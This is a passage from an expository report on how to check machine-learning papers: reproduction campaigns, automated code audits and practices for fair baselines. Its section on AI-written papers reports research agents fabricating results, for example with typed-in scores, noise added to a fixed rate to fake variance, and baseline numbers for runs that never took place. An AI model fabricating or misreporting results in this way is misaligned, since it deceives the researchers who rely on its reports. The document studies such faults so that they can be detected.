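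*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders with other methods at detecting concepts in a model and steering its output, using sets of 500 concepts and two of Google's Gemma models. In the steering test, the model had to answer an ordinary request while mentioning a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Another language model graded whether the concept was present, whether the answer fitted the request and whether it read fluently. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, and fine-tuning the model came second.

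One of the best methods for detecting concepts was almost as simple. It takes the average activations for texts that contain the concept and subtracts the average for texts that do not:

w = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

The more closely a new text's activations line up with w, the more likely the text is to contain the concept. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive in either test.

This comparison put sparse autoencoders at a disadvantage. The simple detection method learned from 144 labelled examples per concept, while the autoencoders learned their features without labels and a language model described those features afterwards. Wu and colleagues were also introducing their own method, which did well in both tests, so the autoencoders were baselines in their table. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that the benchmark understated how well autoencoders can perform. When they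 used labelled data to choose and describe the features, steering worked nearly as well as LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning. So some of the original gap came from choosing the wrong features. Autoencoders probably still steer less well than a plain request in the prompt, since prompting beat fine-tuning in the original benchmark.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of using a language model's activations to answer yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. Some classifiers were trained on autoencoder features, while five standard methods, including logistic regression, were trained on the activations themselves. Both had labelled data, drawn from 113 datasets. One of the researchers, Rajamanoharan, had led the work on the type of autoencoder they mainly tested, so the team had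 no obvious reason to want it to fail.

The researchers tested whether adding autoencoder classifiers to the five standard methods would improve results. For each dataset, they chose the method with the best validation score and recorded its test score, first without the autoencoder classifiers and then with them. With plenty of balanced data, an autoencoder classifier was chosen for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. Autoencoders gave no consistent advantage when examples were scarce, classes were unbalanced, labels were wrong or the test texts differed from the training texts.

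Defenders can reply that sparse autoencoders have uses besides prediction and steering. Both studies started from already-named concepts, which suits methods that learn from labelled examples. An autoencoder doesn't need concepts named in advance, so it might reveal something in a model that nobody had thought to look for. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that autoencoders may be useful for other tasks. They cite earlier studies in which the features helped remove bias from a classifier or stop a model from writing a certain kind of code, though each study looked at a single example and some had weaker baselines than others.

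This reply limits what the two studies can show, but claims about discovery also need to be tested against strong competitors. Kantamneni and colleagues tried autoencoders on some discovery tasks, such as finding mislabelled data and misleading patterns in a dataset. The autoencoders looked promising at first, but the researchers then built better baselines and got similar results without them.

### Whether a new idea has to win

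Some researchers worry that requiring comparison with the strongest competitor would make researchers abandon new ideas too early, since a new approach often starts out worse than one that people have improved for decades. Lin considered this a valid argument even while criticising neural search. He recalls that in the 1990s it was unclear whether new search methods based on language modelling worked better than the old ones, but they gave researchers new ways to think about the problem.

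In October 2018, Google released BERT, a language model trained on large amounts of text, and researchers who used it for search got much better results than the older methods had. A year after his first essay, Lin withdrew his criticism in another, *The neural hype, justified!*, which went online in 2021. If reviewers had rejected all neural search papers in 2018 because RM3 did better, they might have slowed this progress.

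But BERT's success does not make the earlier tables right, because BERT was a different kind of model and RM3 had matched or beaten the neural models in Lin's two examples. Lin wrote that he would have had no complaint if the researchers had included RM3, admitted that it did as well or better, and argued that their new approach was still worth pursuing. McGreivy and Hakim similarly think that a paper should not be rejected for losing to a baseline, but can be rejected for choosing a bad one. Armstrong and colleagues argue that even a significant gain over a poor baseline should not be enough for publication.

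The objection is therefore a good reason to publish methods that lose, but not to leave out the methods that beat them. But authors have good reason to fear that an honest table will keep their papers from being published. Lin describes a win as "pretty much a prerequisite" for publication at the leading search conferences. McGreivy and Hakim examined 232 abstracts that reported experimental results on machine learning for differential equations. Of these, 220 contained only positive results, and none contained only negative ones.

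## Running the released code again

Running a paper's released code takes much less knowledge of the field than identifying a competing method missing from its comparison table. In the summer of 2026, two organisations used AI agents to check more than 2,000 papers from a single conference, and many of the papers' claims could not be reproduced. The failures had very different causes, and only some of them are evidence that a printed number is wrong.

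### Reproductions before AI agents

In 2018 Joelle Pineau led a challenge in which participants tried to reproduce 95 papers from the ICLR conference with whatever materials the authors had provided. They reproduced most of a paper's work in 32.7% of the reported attempts, according to *What is a claim in ML-oriented research*, a post by Jessica on a statistics blog.

Raff (2019) tried to reproduce 255 papers without using their authors' code, and counted a paper as a success if at least 75% of its claims could be reproduced. Jessica reports that more than half succeeded, and the share rose when the original authors helped.

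Papers did better without their code than with it, but the two projects used different papers, people and thresholds, and they tested different things. Code that contains a mistake will usually return the same wrong number when somebody runs it again, whereas someone who writes the method afresh may well avoid the mistake. A fresh version can also fail just because the paper left out a detail. Missing details probably caused some of Raff's failures, since the authors' help made a difference.

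Pineau's challenge is now held every year, and in 2026 it is an official track of NeurIPS. The committee chose from reproductions that had already passed review at the journal TMLR (NeurIPS, *MLRC 2026*, 2026). Checks of that quality cover very few papers a year, and the 2026 challenge accepted 16 reproductions for presentation in Sydney on 10 December (Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, *MLRC 2026*, 2026).

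### SAI's review of 168 oral papers

SAI, a company that reviews research, published a much larger check on 22 July 2026. Its co-founder Chenhao Tan is a computer scientist at the University of Chicago. SAI reviewed all 168 papers that ICML had selected for oral presentation that year, about 0.7% of the 23,918 submissions. Its agents downloaded whatever code, models and data the authors had released, set up the software, ran the experiments and compared the results with each of the paper's claims. Each paper's score was the share of its checkable claims that the agents reproduced.

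The figures below come from two Chinese press accounts of SAI's report, 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026) and 程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Oral papers reviewed | 168 |
| Papers with released code | 104 |
| Completed reproductions | 105 |
| Papers with at least five checkable claims | 92 |
| Papers with more than 40% of claims reproduced | 34 |
| Papers with more than 80% of claims reproduced | 8 |
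| Median score | 28–30% |
| Median score without experiments that did not run, stopped early or exceeded the hardware | 42–50% |

The two accounts use different denominators for the 34 and the 8. 机器之心 uses the 105 completed reproductions, while 程 uses the 92 papers with at least five checkable claims. The denominator is more likely 92, because 程's version is more specific and a reporter could easily have produced the other by combining figures from different parts of SAI's report. The choice makes little difference, since the share of papers above 40% is 32% with 105 and 37% with 92, and the share above 80% is 8% with 105 and 9% with 92. Neither account explains how SAI completed 105 reproductions when only 104 papers had code.

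程 also describes the remaining 58 of the 92 papers as impossible to reproduce, which is an exaggeration. A paper with two of its five checkable claims reproduced scores exactly 40% and would be among the 58. The top group is also harder to enter than it sounds, because a paper with five claims can exceed 80% only if all five are reproduced.

SAI's two medians differ because the lower one counts experiments that nobody managed to run as failures and the higher one excludes them. Suppose a paper makes ten checkable claims. Three reproduce, four don't, and three need more hardware than the reviewer has. The paper scores 30% if the last three count as failures and 3/7, or 43%, if we exclude them. These numbers are invented, but they are close to SAI's medians. The second method is better for a reader who wants to know whether a printed number is right, but even then more than half of a typical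 paper's tested claims failed to reproduce.

Hardware was a serious limit on rerunning the code. SAI estimated that rerunning everything in a paper would cost a median of about $8,900 at Google Cloud's list prices. The estimate was more than $100,000 for 17 of the 105 papers, and almost $2.2 million for the most expensive.

SAI's business also gives it a reason to find that ordinary peer review misses a lot, but anyone with the released files can check some of its findings. One paper reported that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters (its internal numbers), but 6.31% were trained in the released model, about eight times as many. The median is harder to trust, because an agent's mistake in setting up an experiment lowers a paper's score just as a false claim does.

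### Why success rates vary so much

Other projects have found far higher rates. In *ReproBridge*, about 70% of the measurements from 36 ICML papers had compatible results. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, Hans and Bilionis (2026) had an agent work from the papers' materials alone. The agent had to turn each claim into a target, such as an error below 5%, and could finish only when its files contained evidence for every target. According to the summary *Replicating ML Papers with Agents*, the agent matched all 158 targets in twelve runs on four papers.

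Four papers are far too few to compare with SAI's 105. But the same study found that repeated runs divided the same paper into different targets, which is a problem for any score defined as a share of claims. If a method's results can be reproduced on nine of ten datasets, an agent that treats each dataset as a claim will record 90%, while one that treats "our method works on all ten datasets" as a single claim will record 0%.

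The agents' ability matters too, although it's probably a smaller problem than it was. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues treat accuracy on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of whether agents can rerun scientific code, as saturated. They also warn that agents can do well on such a test by taking shortcuts. And a benchmark needs known answers, so somebody must already have got its code to work, which isn't guaranteed for the code behind a new conference paper. In *RECLAIM*, which did not test the strongest commercial models, the best agent reproduced only 41% of the papers that had released everything.

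### Checking 2,226 papers in 19 days

Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, organised an even larger campaign with alphaXiv, a site for discussing research papers. It ran from 15 July to 2 August 2026 and was open to anyone with a coding agent (Hugging Face, *ICML 2026 Agent Repro*, 2026). Participants published a logbook of the experiments, simplifications, failures and results in each attempt, and an automated judge gave each claim a verdict.

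Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 of the papers accepted at ICML. The judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers, and 266 papers, or 12%, were fully reproduced. In 23%, at least one claim was falsified or contested. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. These groups overlap because a paper can have both a verified claim and a falsified one.

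The 23% is not the share of papers with a false result, because a paper can receive many verdicts and any of them could be wrong. Papers had about three logbooks each on average, and the two leading participants tested about five claims per logbook, so a typical paper may have received around 16 verdicts. If an agent or the judge wrongly rejected a true claim just 2% of the time, and these errors were independent, 1 − 0.98¹⁶, or 28%, of flawless papers would still have at least one claim marked as falsified. Participants didn't spread their attempts evenly, and errors cluster on difficult papers, so the true effect is probably smaller.

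Some of the faults were real. Abid lists a flawed theorem about robustness, a training objective that differed between a paper's theory and its code, and an evaluation distorted by padding tokens, which are filler added to make inputs the same length. Several authors contacted by the organisers confirmed the findings and began corrections. Human reviewers found that other supposed falsifications were wrong.

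In its opening notice, *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026), Hugging Face offered $20 of computing credit to each of the first 750 participants to apply. SAI's median estimate for rerunning one oral paper in full is 445 times that amount. Participants could spend their own money, and the average ICML paper may be cheaper to rerun than an oral, but many could afford only a reduced version of the original experiment.

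### Small substitutes and an automated judge

The organisers tried to distinguish reduced experiments from full ones. Hugging Face's instructions for agents, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, required at least one substantial experiment for every empirical claim where feasible, and agents had to state its scale relative to the paper's. An agent could use a small or artificial substitute only if the real setup was unavailable or out of reach, and then had to label the result "toy" and explain the obstacle.

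But an agent could also replace a paper's language model with a similar open one, if the model was not the paper's contribution, and the result did not count as a toy result. A claim could therefore be verified with a model that the authors never used. If a method works on a second model, that is useful evidence that it works generally, but it doesn't check the number in the table and can't show that a baseline's score on the first model was right.

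Some toy experiments had almost nothing to do with the paper. SPEED-Bench is a benchmark for speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a faster process draft its next words. JIghomena, in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, tested it by giving five school-competition maths problems to a different model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved three. The participant estimated that this would earn toy credit for five claims. One was that SPEED-Bench has one part chosen for varied content and another with inputs of fixed lengths, which can be checked by looking at the dataset but not by solving maths problems.

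The judge was a language model, GLM-5.2, which gave two points for a verified or falsified claim, one for a toy result and none for an inconclusive one. These details come from a commenter who rebuilt the leaderboard from its public files, in reply to a post by ProCreations, the second-place participant. The commenter found 405 cases in which the judge had marked an identically worded claim about the same paper as verified in one logbook and falsified in another. These cases came from 240 papers, close to the organisers' count of 242 with conflicting results. ProCreations had 267 falsified claims, 142 of which were marked as verified in another participant's logbook.

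One of these disputes concerned a mathematical result about neural networks that was supposed to hold for values of a parameter α up to and including 2/3. ProCreations tested α = 2/3 on networks of 60 different widths and found that the result failed. Another participant tested four values between 0.1 and 0.5 at three widths, found that the result held, and attributed a miss at 0.66 to slow convergence. The judge accepted both logbooks because each contained evidence for its own conclusion. As the commenter put it, "the verdict field describes the logbook, not the paper". ProCreations seems to have the better case, since a claim that includes an endpoint is false if it fails there.

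Someone reading the two logbooks together could probably have resolved the conflict, but the pace left little time for reading. ProCreations submitted 352 logbooks that counted, an average of more than 18 a day during the campaign. The organisers promised to review logbooks themselves before awarding prizes.

Rewarding participants equally for agreeing or disagreeing with a paper gave them no reason to prefer agreeing, but also no reason to repeat a surprising result before publishing it.

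### Which failures count against a number

When a paper "fails to reproduce," readers need to know how it failed. The table sorts the main kinds of failure by how much each should change their opinion of the printed number.

| What happened | Case | Evidence against the number |
|---|---|---|
| A file or script is missing | One ICML oral has a table of scores from a judge model, but SAI found neither the model nor a script for the table | None, but nobody can trace the number |
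| The experiment needs a model that its owner has withdrawn | Four ICML orals | None, and nobody can repeat the experiment |
| The hardware or money runs out | The experiments SAI could not complete | None |
| The agent makes a mistake or tests something else | Maths problems used to test SPEED-Bench | None |
| A reduced experiment gives a different result | Many of the campaign's tests were small | Weak |
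| The text disagrees with the paper's own tables | The REL benchmark, described below | Strong against the sentence, little against the table |
| The released model differs from its description | 6.31% of parameters trained, not 0.77% | Strong against the description |
| The full experiment runs as described and gives a clearly different result | No single case here is documented well enough | Strong |

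Even the strong cases may have an innocent explanation. Authors may release the wrong version of a model by accident, in which case the paper's numbers could still be right for the version they tested. And "clearly different" has to mean different by more than the variation between seeds. If a paper reports the mean of five runs and someone reruns the code once, the standard deviation of the difference is √(1 + 1/5), or about 1.1, times that of a single run. If the standard deviation between seeds is one point, a gap of two points or more would turn up about 7% of the time even if nothing was wrong.

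Small experiments can make a method look better or worse than it is, because some methods depend heavily on scale. Rerunning the newer optimizers on small models would confirm a speedup that mostly disappears on larger ones. BERT4Rec needs long training, so a shortened run would understate its performance.

The REL case shows that "falsified" can refer to a slip in the writing. REL tests how well language models reason about relations between things. In *Falsification logbook*, a participant marked all six of the paper's extracted claims as false by recalculating them from the paper's tables and figures, without running a model. One claim was that scores on part of the benchmark fell by 45% as the difficulty level rose from 3 to 9. In the paper's data, the fall is 26.13 points, or 35.19%. The mistake is worth correcting, but the models still did much worse on the harder problems.

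Missing files are not evidence that a number is right or wrong. A paper without code can't fail a rerun, so a public list of failures will consist mostly of authors who released something. Of the 168 ICML orals, 64 had no released code, although papers.cool's *ICML.2026* (2026) shows that the orals include theoretical work, some of which may have had no experiments to run. Trusting those 64 papers more than a paper with a 40% score would reward authors for sharing less.

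### When the numbers come out and the comparison is still wrong

Rerunning code can also produce false confidence. Kapoor and Narayanan examined studies that used machine learning to predict the outbreak of civil wars. Twelve had code, data and a suitable test, and four of those reported that machine learning beat the baseline, logistic regression. When Kapoor and Narayanan reran those four, they reproduced all the published rankings, but every analysis contained leakage, meaning that information the model shouldn't have had reached it during training. After they corrected the errors, machine learning beat logistic regression in only one.

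In one study, the researchers filled in missing values using the training and test data together, including 95% of the missing values in the test data. Other researchers reused this data, so their results seemed to confirm the first study independently. Another error was to include variables that stood in for the outcome. Without these variables, the machine-learning models performed worse than even a rule that predicts war wherever there was war the year before.

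Rerunning the code also fails to expose an under-tuned baseline, because the script contains the poor settings. The MovieLens baselines would have gone undetected for this reason. In the 2026 campaigns, an agent that ran a new method and its baseline from the released scripts and found the reported gap would have had good grounds to mark the claim as verified.

Agents may not have run the baselines very often. The totals from the two campaigns do not separate claims about baselines from other claims, so the share about baselines is unknown. The sample entry in Hugging Face's instructions compares only one score with its published value: "measured 0.841 F1 vs 0.843 reported (within noise)". Agents had to record their hardware, their settings and the scale of each experiment, but not whether the baseline had received as much tuning as the new method. *ReproBridge* left out all baseline scores.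 None of the faults described above, from SAI or the open campaign, is an under-tuned baseline, though these are only the examples people chose to publicise.

Checking the tuning would also take more computing than a rerun. In the invented leaf-photograph table, repeating Alder's row takes five training runs, one for each seed. Giving Alder the same search as Birch would take 40 runs to choose a setting and five more to measure it, which is nine times as much computing. Few participants with $20 of credit would have chosen to spend it on this.

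A successful rerun makes such a test possible because it gives the checker a working version of both methods to change. Kapoor and Narayanan could correct the civil-war studies only because they had the data and working code. They could not have found any of the four errors from the text of the papers.

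## Reading the code against the paper

Reading a paper's scripts may reveal settings that put the baseline at a disadvantage, whereas rerunning the scripts would only repeat the same comparison. Checking a paper's code against its text and tables is called a code audit. Volunteer reviewers rarely have time to audit an unfamiliar repository (the files that authors release), so most of the recent evidence comes from audits by language models.

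### What an auditor looks for

An auditor picks cells in the results table for both the baseline and the new method, and looks for the code that produced each number.

| Question | Where to look | Bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Is there any code for the baseline? | Model files, or a link to the original authors' code | Only the new method is there |
| Which command produced this cell? | Run scripts and saved logs | Someone typed the score into the script that draws the table |
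| Do both methods get the same data and splits? | Data-loading code, configuration files | The baseline gets fewer examples or poorer inputs |
| Does the same code score both methods? | Evaluation script | Each method has its own scorer |
| How many settings did each method get? | Search scripts | Only the new method has one |
| Did the test set influence any choice? | Training loop | The script keeps the version of the model with the best test score |

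None of these signs proves that a comparison is unfair. Authors who copied a baseline's score have no code to release for it, although they should name the source. If both methods' scripts keep the version of the model with the best test score, both scores are too high, but the ranking may still be right.

Some mismatches can't be seen from the paper alone. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged reviews of papers from *Nature* journals. One AI reviewer read the code behind a brain study that described 1,000 random rounds of cross-validation (repeatedly holding out part of the data for testing). The code actually ran 68 fixed splits, one for each brain region.

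In the invented leaf-photograph comparison, one line of configuration can handicap the baseline. Suppose Birch releases the code behind the 79.4% it reported for its reimplementation of Alder. Birch correctly states that both methods used the same photographs and the same split, but it doesn't mention image size. Birch's configuration file contains the line `image_size: 256`, and Alder's contains `image_size: 128`. Alder therefore gets a quarter as many pixels, which may erase the fine teeth along a leaf's edge that help to distinguish species. A rerun would return 79.4% and confirm Birch's 4.6-point gain, but an auditor who compared the two files would see the difference within a minute.

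The auditor still wouldn't know how much the line matters. If Alder's original code also uses 128 pixels, Birch only followed the original default, though Birch's own method still had more detail to work with. If the original uses 256, the line could explain much of the 3.7-point gap between the reimplementation and the original code. Changing the number and retraining Alder with five seeds would show how much difference it makes.

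### What the files cannot settle

A code audit is less useful when the baseline's problem is a poor hyperparameter search. On MovieLens, for example, an auditor would have needed the Netflix Prize contestants' experience to question the ranges searched, and even then could not have told from the code what score better ranges would give.

The released code may also differ from the code that produced the table. *SCICOQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026), a collection of mismatches between papers and code, lists several innocent reasons for them. Authors may update the code without updating the paper, simplify the paper to make it readable, or leave the writing to someone who did not write the code. Saved logs help because they can record the settings and score of an actual run. Without them, the `128` in Alder's file might be left over from a quick test, and the table might come from a fair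 run that nobody can now identify.

### An audit of 100 NeurIPS papers

In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues audited a random sample of 100 empirical papers from the conference's main track. Their system, AuditOwl, uses a language-model agent to compare each paper's claims with the code in its repository. A second, independent pass then tries to refute each finding. The surviving findings cite specific places in the paper and the code, and about half include a small test, written by the agent, that anyone can run.

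AuditOwl could retrieve code for 87 of the 100 papers. It found 609 discrepancies in those 87, a median of seven per paper, and rated 388 of them as high or medium severity. Most were missing code or differences between the paper's description and the code, but there were also bugs and serious errors of method. AuditOwl found the code that produced every result it traced for only 8% of papers. In the rest, at least one traced result had no visible origin in the code, or AuditOwl failed to find it.

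The headline figures combine baselines and new methods, so they don't show how many of the 609 discrepancies put a baseline at a disadvantage. Authors mostly release code to let others use the new method, and may well leave out the baseline scripts. The 8% therefore makes it likely that readers often can't trace a baseline's score, but it isn't evidence that the score is too low.

Eleven machine-learning researchers judged 120 of AuditOwl's findings, from 30 papers. They considered two findings (1.7%) incorrect and 12 (10.0%) incorrect or trivial. With a sample of 120, the true rate of incorrect findings could be as high as about 6%, which is still low. But the researchers' judgements don't cover what AuditOwl overlooked.

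### How much automated auditors miss

Measuring what an auditor misses requires a list of known faults. Baumgärtner and Gurevych collected 92 real mismatches between paper and code from 72 papers, using published reproductions and complaints posted on GitHub. In one case, the paper describes rescaling and shifting a network's internal values, but the code first limits both the scale and the shift to between 0 and 1. The collection also has 543 artificial mismatches, most of which a language model inserted into real repositories.

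Baumgärtner and Gurevych gave 22 models the papers and code. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, each found 43 of the 92 real mismatches (46.7%). Newer models have since overtaken both and would probably find more. A second test suggests that the low scores were not just due to an incomplete list of mismatches. For 20 papers, the researchers added all other mismatches, except minor ones, that three models had found and a human had confirmed. Each of the three had found only 41% to 56% of the resulting 129. These figures are probably too high, because the 129 don't include mismatches that everyone overlooked.

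The models did worst on details that are in the code but not in the paper. A model can search the code for a step that the paper describes, but to find an important omission it has to decide which of the many undescribed details in a repository matter. Alder's image size is this kind of detail. *Dude* (2026) tries to solve the problem by also auditing from code to paper. After a first pass from paper to code, one of its agents goes through the code by category, including data, training and evaluation, and lists notable choices that the first pass did not cover.

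SCICOQA also leaves out much that could weaken a baseline. It excludes bugs, as well as default hyperparameters that differ from the paper's if a user can restore the paper's values through a configuration file. These exclusions make sense for testing whether code implements a described method, but they mean that 46.7% is not an estimate of how often a model would notice an unfair comparison.

In *ReproRepo*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) assembled a much larger list of 7,553 problems that GitHub users had reported in the code of 1,149 papers. Agents read each paper and its repository without running anything and predicted which problems users would hit. The best agent was OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5. For 89.7% of the ICLR 2026 papers, at least one of its first ten findings was related to a problem a user had reported, but it pinpointed only 25.4% of the individual problems. A finding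 could count as related if it concerned the same evaluation code but a different fault. Such a finding can help someone debug the code, but a reader needs to know the exact fault to tell whether a baseline's score is too low.

The agents were best at spotting wrong setups that cause no error message, and these setups made up more than half of the reported problems. They had more trouble with code that silently produces a wrong number, because finding the mistake often requires running the code.

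Li and colleagues also examined 89 cases in which the agent's top finding did not match the single problem users had reported. All 89 findings had concrete evidence behind them, but most concerned documentation, software versions or missing files. Only three concerned a difference between the paper's experimental protocol and the code's. This is probably largely because the agents were told to look for obstacles to reproduction, not unfair comparisons. An auditor who cares about baselines should ask about them directly.

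### Adding execution and a literature search

In *FactReview*, Yue, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that extracts a paper's main claims, searches for related work and, if there is code, runs it. The system then uses this evidence to label each claim as supported, partially supported, in conflict with the evidence or inconclusive. For a comparison table, the literature search could reveal a competing method that the table leaves out, which the code alone cannot do.

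They tested the system on 35 machine-learning papers, 20 of which had code it could try to run. It got usable evidence from 11 of the 20 at first and from 13 after repairs. Missing baselines accounted for five of the 36 recorded causes of failure, fewer than software setup, crashes or unavailable metrics. Withholding the results of running the code changed 17.0% of the labels, while withholding the literature search and reading changed 5.7%. So running the code mattered more for these claims, even though it worked for only about a third of the papers.

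The system extracted 435 claims and labelled 250 of them as partially supported and only four as in conflict. Often a claim held on only some of the datasets or metrics it covered. A careful reader can sometimes find such overstatement in the table itself.

Yue and colleagues let the system fix file paths and install missing packages, but not change the models, data, evaluation or baselines. This keeps the test faithful to the original experiments. It also means the system would run Alder at 128 pixels and report that it had reproduced the number.

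### Papers written by AI agents

In a paper written by people, a baseline's score usually comes from a real run, even if that run was badly configured. AI agents can now write whole papers, and some have reported scores for experiments they never ran.

In *FABSCORE*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues checked 144 such papers. Three automated research systems produced 90 of them, and the other 54 were submissions to Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with an AI as the main author. An agent extracted 6,978 claims, mostly individual numbers, and checked them by reading the code and running it where necessary. It verified 50.0% of the claims, could not verify 28.8% and classed 21.2% as fabricated. "Fabricated" is a strong word here, because the category covers any conflict between the paper and the code or its output, including one caused by an honest bug.

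Many cases, though, were fabrications rather than honest bugs. In 1,174 of the fabricated claims, the code did not carry out the procedure in the paper, and in 44.6% of those it used hardcoded or simulated values in place of part of the experiment. One conference paper claimed a 15–30% improvement over existing graph networks on real datasets. Its repository had no experiment making that comparison on real data, only a typed-in list of scores labeled "Our Method". Another paper reported a success rate of 85.5 ± 4.5%. Its script added random noise to a fixed rate of 0.85, which also produced a believable standard deviation.

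The rate depends heavily on the system, from 0.4% of claims for FARS, the newest, to 53.6% for MLR-Agent. The overall 21.2% therefore depends on which papers were in the sample, and current systems may do much better. For the papers in this sample, however, 21.2% is probably too low. On 30 of them, Chen and colleagues compared two coding agents and had people check every alleged fabrication. The checkers confirmed 142 of the 144 alleged by Anthropic's Claude Code and 270 of the 337 alleged by Codex. The researchers used Claude Code for the full study because it produced fewer false positives, but it seems to have missed many real fabrications.

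*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) examined 117 papers written by three coding agents across 13 areas of computer science. Two of the researchers inspected each paper with its code and logs. All three agents tended to compare their methods with older baselines, even when they had discussed newer ones in the related-work section. One agent, Kimi Code, sometimes reported scores for baselines it had never run. Some baselines appeared in an agent's experimental plan but not in its code. One paper on data-cleaning pipelines closely resembled an earlier method, ShapleyPipe, but did not cite it or compare against it.

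Zhang and colleagues call such omissions common but do not count them. Among the faults they did count, conflicts between a paper and its code or results appeared in 5% of Codex's papers, 31% of Claude Code's and 77% of Kimi Code's. Reviewers who see only the text have little chance of noticing such faults. An automated reviewer that read only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as human submissions to ICLR. Reviewers with access to the files scored them 0.85 points lower, but these were different reviewers, so access may not explain the whole difference.

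Rerunning the code does not always catch these faults either. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) audited 96 repositories from one automated research system. Reruns reproduced the reported numbers in 33 of them, but in eight of those 33 the code did not match the system's description of the method. Seven of the 96 repositories let test data or answers leak into training, tuning or the choice of seed.

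A single row can combine results from several methods without saying so. *ScientistOne* (2026) describes two agent-written papers that each present one algorithm, but in both cases the code chooses between several solvers based on a variable that neither paper discloses. If an agent picks the best solver for each test but runs only one version of the baseline, the comparison is unfair even if every number is correct.

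### False alarms and reviewers' time

Audits of the same 96 repositories also raised many false alarms. The researchers inspected the repositories themselves and found that the code contradicted the report in 28 and was consistent with it in 68. The published accuracy and recall imply that their system, ReAgent, flagged 23 of the 28 but also 16 of the 68. An alternative that only read the code flagged all 28 and 66 of the 68, so its warnings barely distinguished the two groups. But this alternative was a baseline in the paper's own table, and it may have been a weak one because Shen and colleagues adapted it from a tool built to find other kinds of fault.

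Even when most of a tool's findings are accurate, many papers can receive a false alarm. If 10% of AuditOwl's findings are incorrect or trivial, and errors are independent, a paper with seven findings has a 52% chance of at least one such finding. *ReproRepo* reports a lower false-positive rate, at most 3.5%, but this measures something narrower. Li and colleagues ran the agents on code after its authors had fixed a reported problem, and counted a false positive only when an agent still reported that same problem.

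Some false alarms are easy to dismiss. Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* on one submission rated the code's use of "gpt-5", "o3" and "o4-mini" a critical fault because the auditing model classified them as nonexistent. Other flags are hard to resolve. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) followed up 20 cases in which an automated auditor had flagged code that counted as correct. In two, the code gave a different output from the reference solution. In nine, the outputs agreed on every input the researchers could extract from the auditor's finding. The other nine findings contained no valid input to test.

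Someone has to check which of the faults an audit reports are real, but the audit can still save time overall. Yue and colleagues found that reviewers took an average of 50.6 minutes with the paper alone, 31.6 with the paper and FactReview's report, and 21.3 when they also had a one-page visual summary. Reviewers with these aids also covered more of the main claims. The study had few reviewers. It also used the same papers in all three conditions, so familiarity could explain part of the saving if anyone saw a paper twice.

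Reading is also much cheaper than rerunning. The best agent in *ReproRepo* cost $1.26 per run on the ICLR papers, while SAI's median estimate for rerunning everything in an ICML oral is about 7,000 times that. At $1.26 per run, an auditor can afford to read every paper and save reruns for suspicious lines.

Asking the authors can take even less work. Birch's authors could probably explain the `128` in a sentence. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes a procedure in which an agent drafts questions about the code, a human reviewer approves the ones worth asking, and the authors reply or repair the code before a second check.

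## What would make a comparison checkable

Baselines are hard to check mainly because readers have to reconstruct things that the authors already knew. An auditor who finds `image_size: 128` in Alder's file can only guess whether that setting produced the printed 79.4%. Birch's authors could have removed this doubt by saving a log of the run. Ten practices would give readers this kind of information, ranging from some that take minutes to others that take more computing than the original experiment.

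### Labels and scores

The easiest practice is to add a column to the table stating which paper each number came from or which code produced it. This exposes scores copied from a different data split, and reimplementations listed under the original's name. In *REFORMS*, a 32-item checklist for scientific studies that rely on machine learning, Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2023) ask authors to identify the exact version of their code. Baselines need the same label, because their scores can change when a library's maintainers fix a bug. There is little evidence on whether such labels lead authors to choose better baselines, but errors are hard to trace without them, as the faulty versions of GRU4Rec showed.

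Authors who rerun or rewrite a baseline can also print the original paper's score beside their own. A large gap suggests a bug, poor settings or different data. Looking up the original score requires no new experiment, but an exact comparison requires running the baseline on the original data. This practice would have flagged a problem with the original BERT4Rec code at its default settings. It would also have put Shao and colleagues' low starting score next to the higher one others had already measured.

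Publishing the score for every seed takes almost no effort and lets readers redo the statistics. Error bars alone are ambiguous because some papers report the standard deviation and others the standard error, which for five runs is less than half as large. NeurIPS asks authors to say which one they used and which source of variation it covers. A list of scores removes the ambiguity between standard deviation and standard error, but authors could still run ten seeds and list only the best five.

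Eimer, Schäpermeier and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research*, also recommend saving each model's individual predictions, so that others can compute new metrics without retraining. Predictions also make small gaps easier to judge. Suppose two methods each get about 84% of 1,000 test photographs right. On 60 photographs only one method is right, the first on 33 and the second on 27, so the first leads by 0.6 points. A reader who has only the two accuracies would estimate the standard error of that lead at about 1.6 points, while a reader who has the predictions would get √60/1,000, or about 0.8 points.

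### Equal tuning

Authors can expose an under-tuned baseline by stating how many settings they tried for each method, over what ranges, and how they chose the best one. This takes a few lines, while giving the baseline an equal search requires more training runs, about 40 in Alder's case.

Eimer and colleagues compiled their advice from COSEAL, a research network that studies how to choose and configure algorithms. They recommend tuning every method, including the baselines, in the same way and explaining any exceptions. They also recommend that the range searched for each setting include its existing default. If the new method is a tuning method, they suggest comparing it with random search given two, four or ten times as much computing, to show how much extra computing random search would need to match it.

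NAACL, a language-processing conference, used a *Reproducibility Checklist* in 2021 under which authors also report the validation score corresponding to each test score. If they release a log of the whole search over settings too, a reader can check whether the setting they chose had the best validation score. If it didn't, they may have chosen it by looking at the test set.

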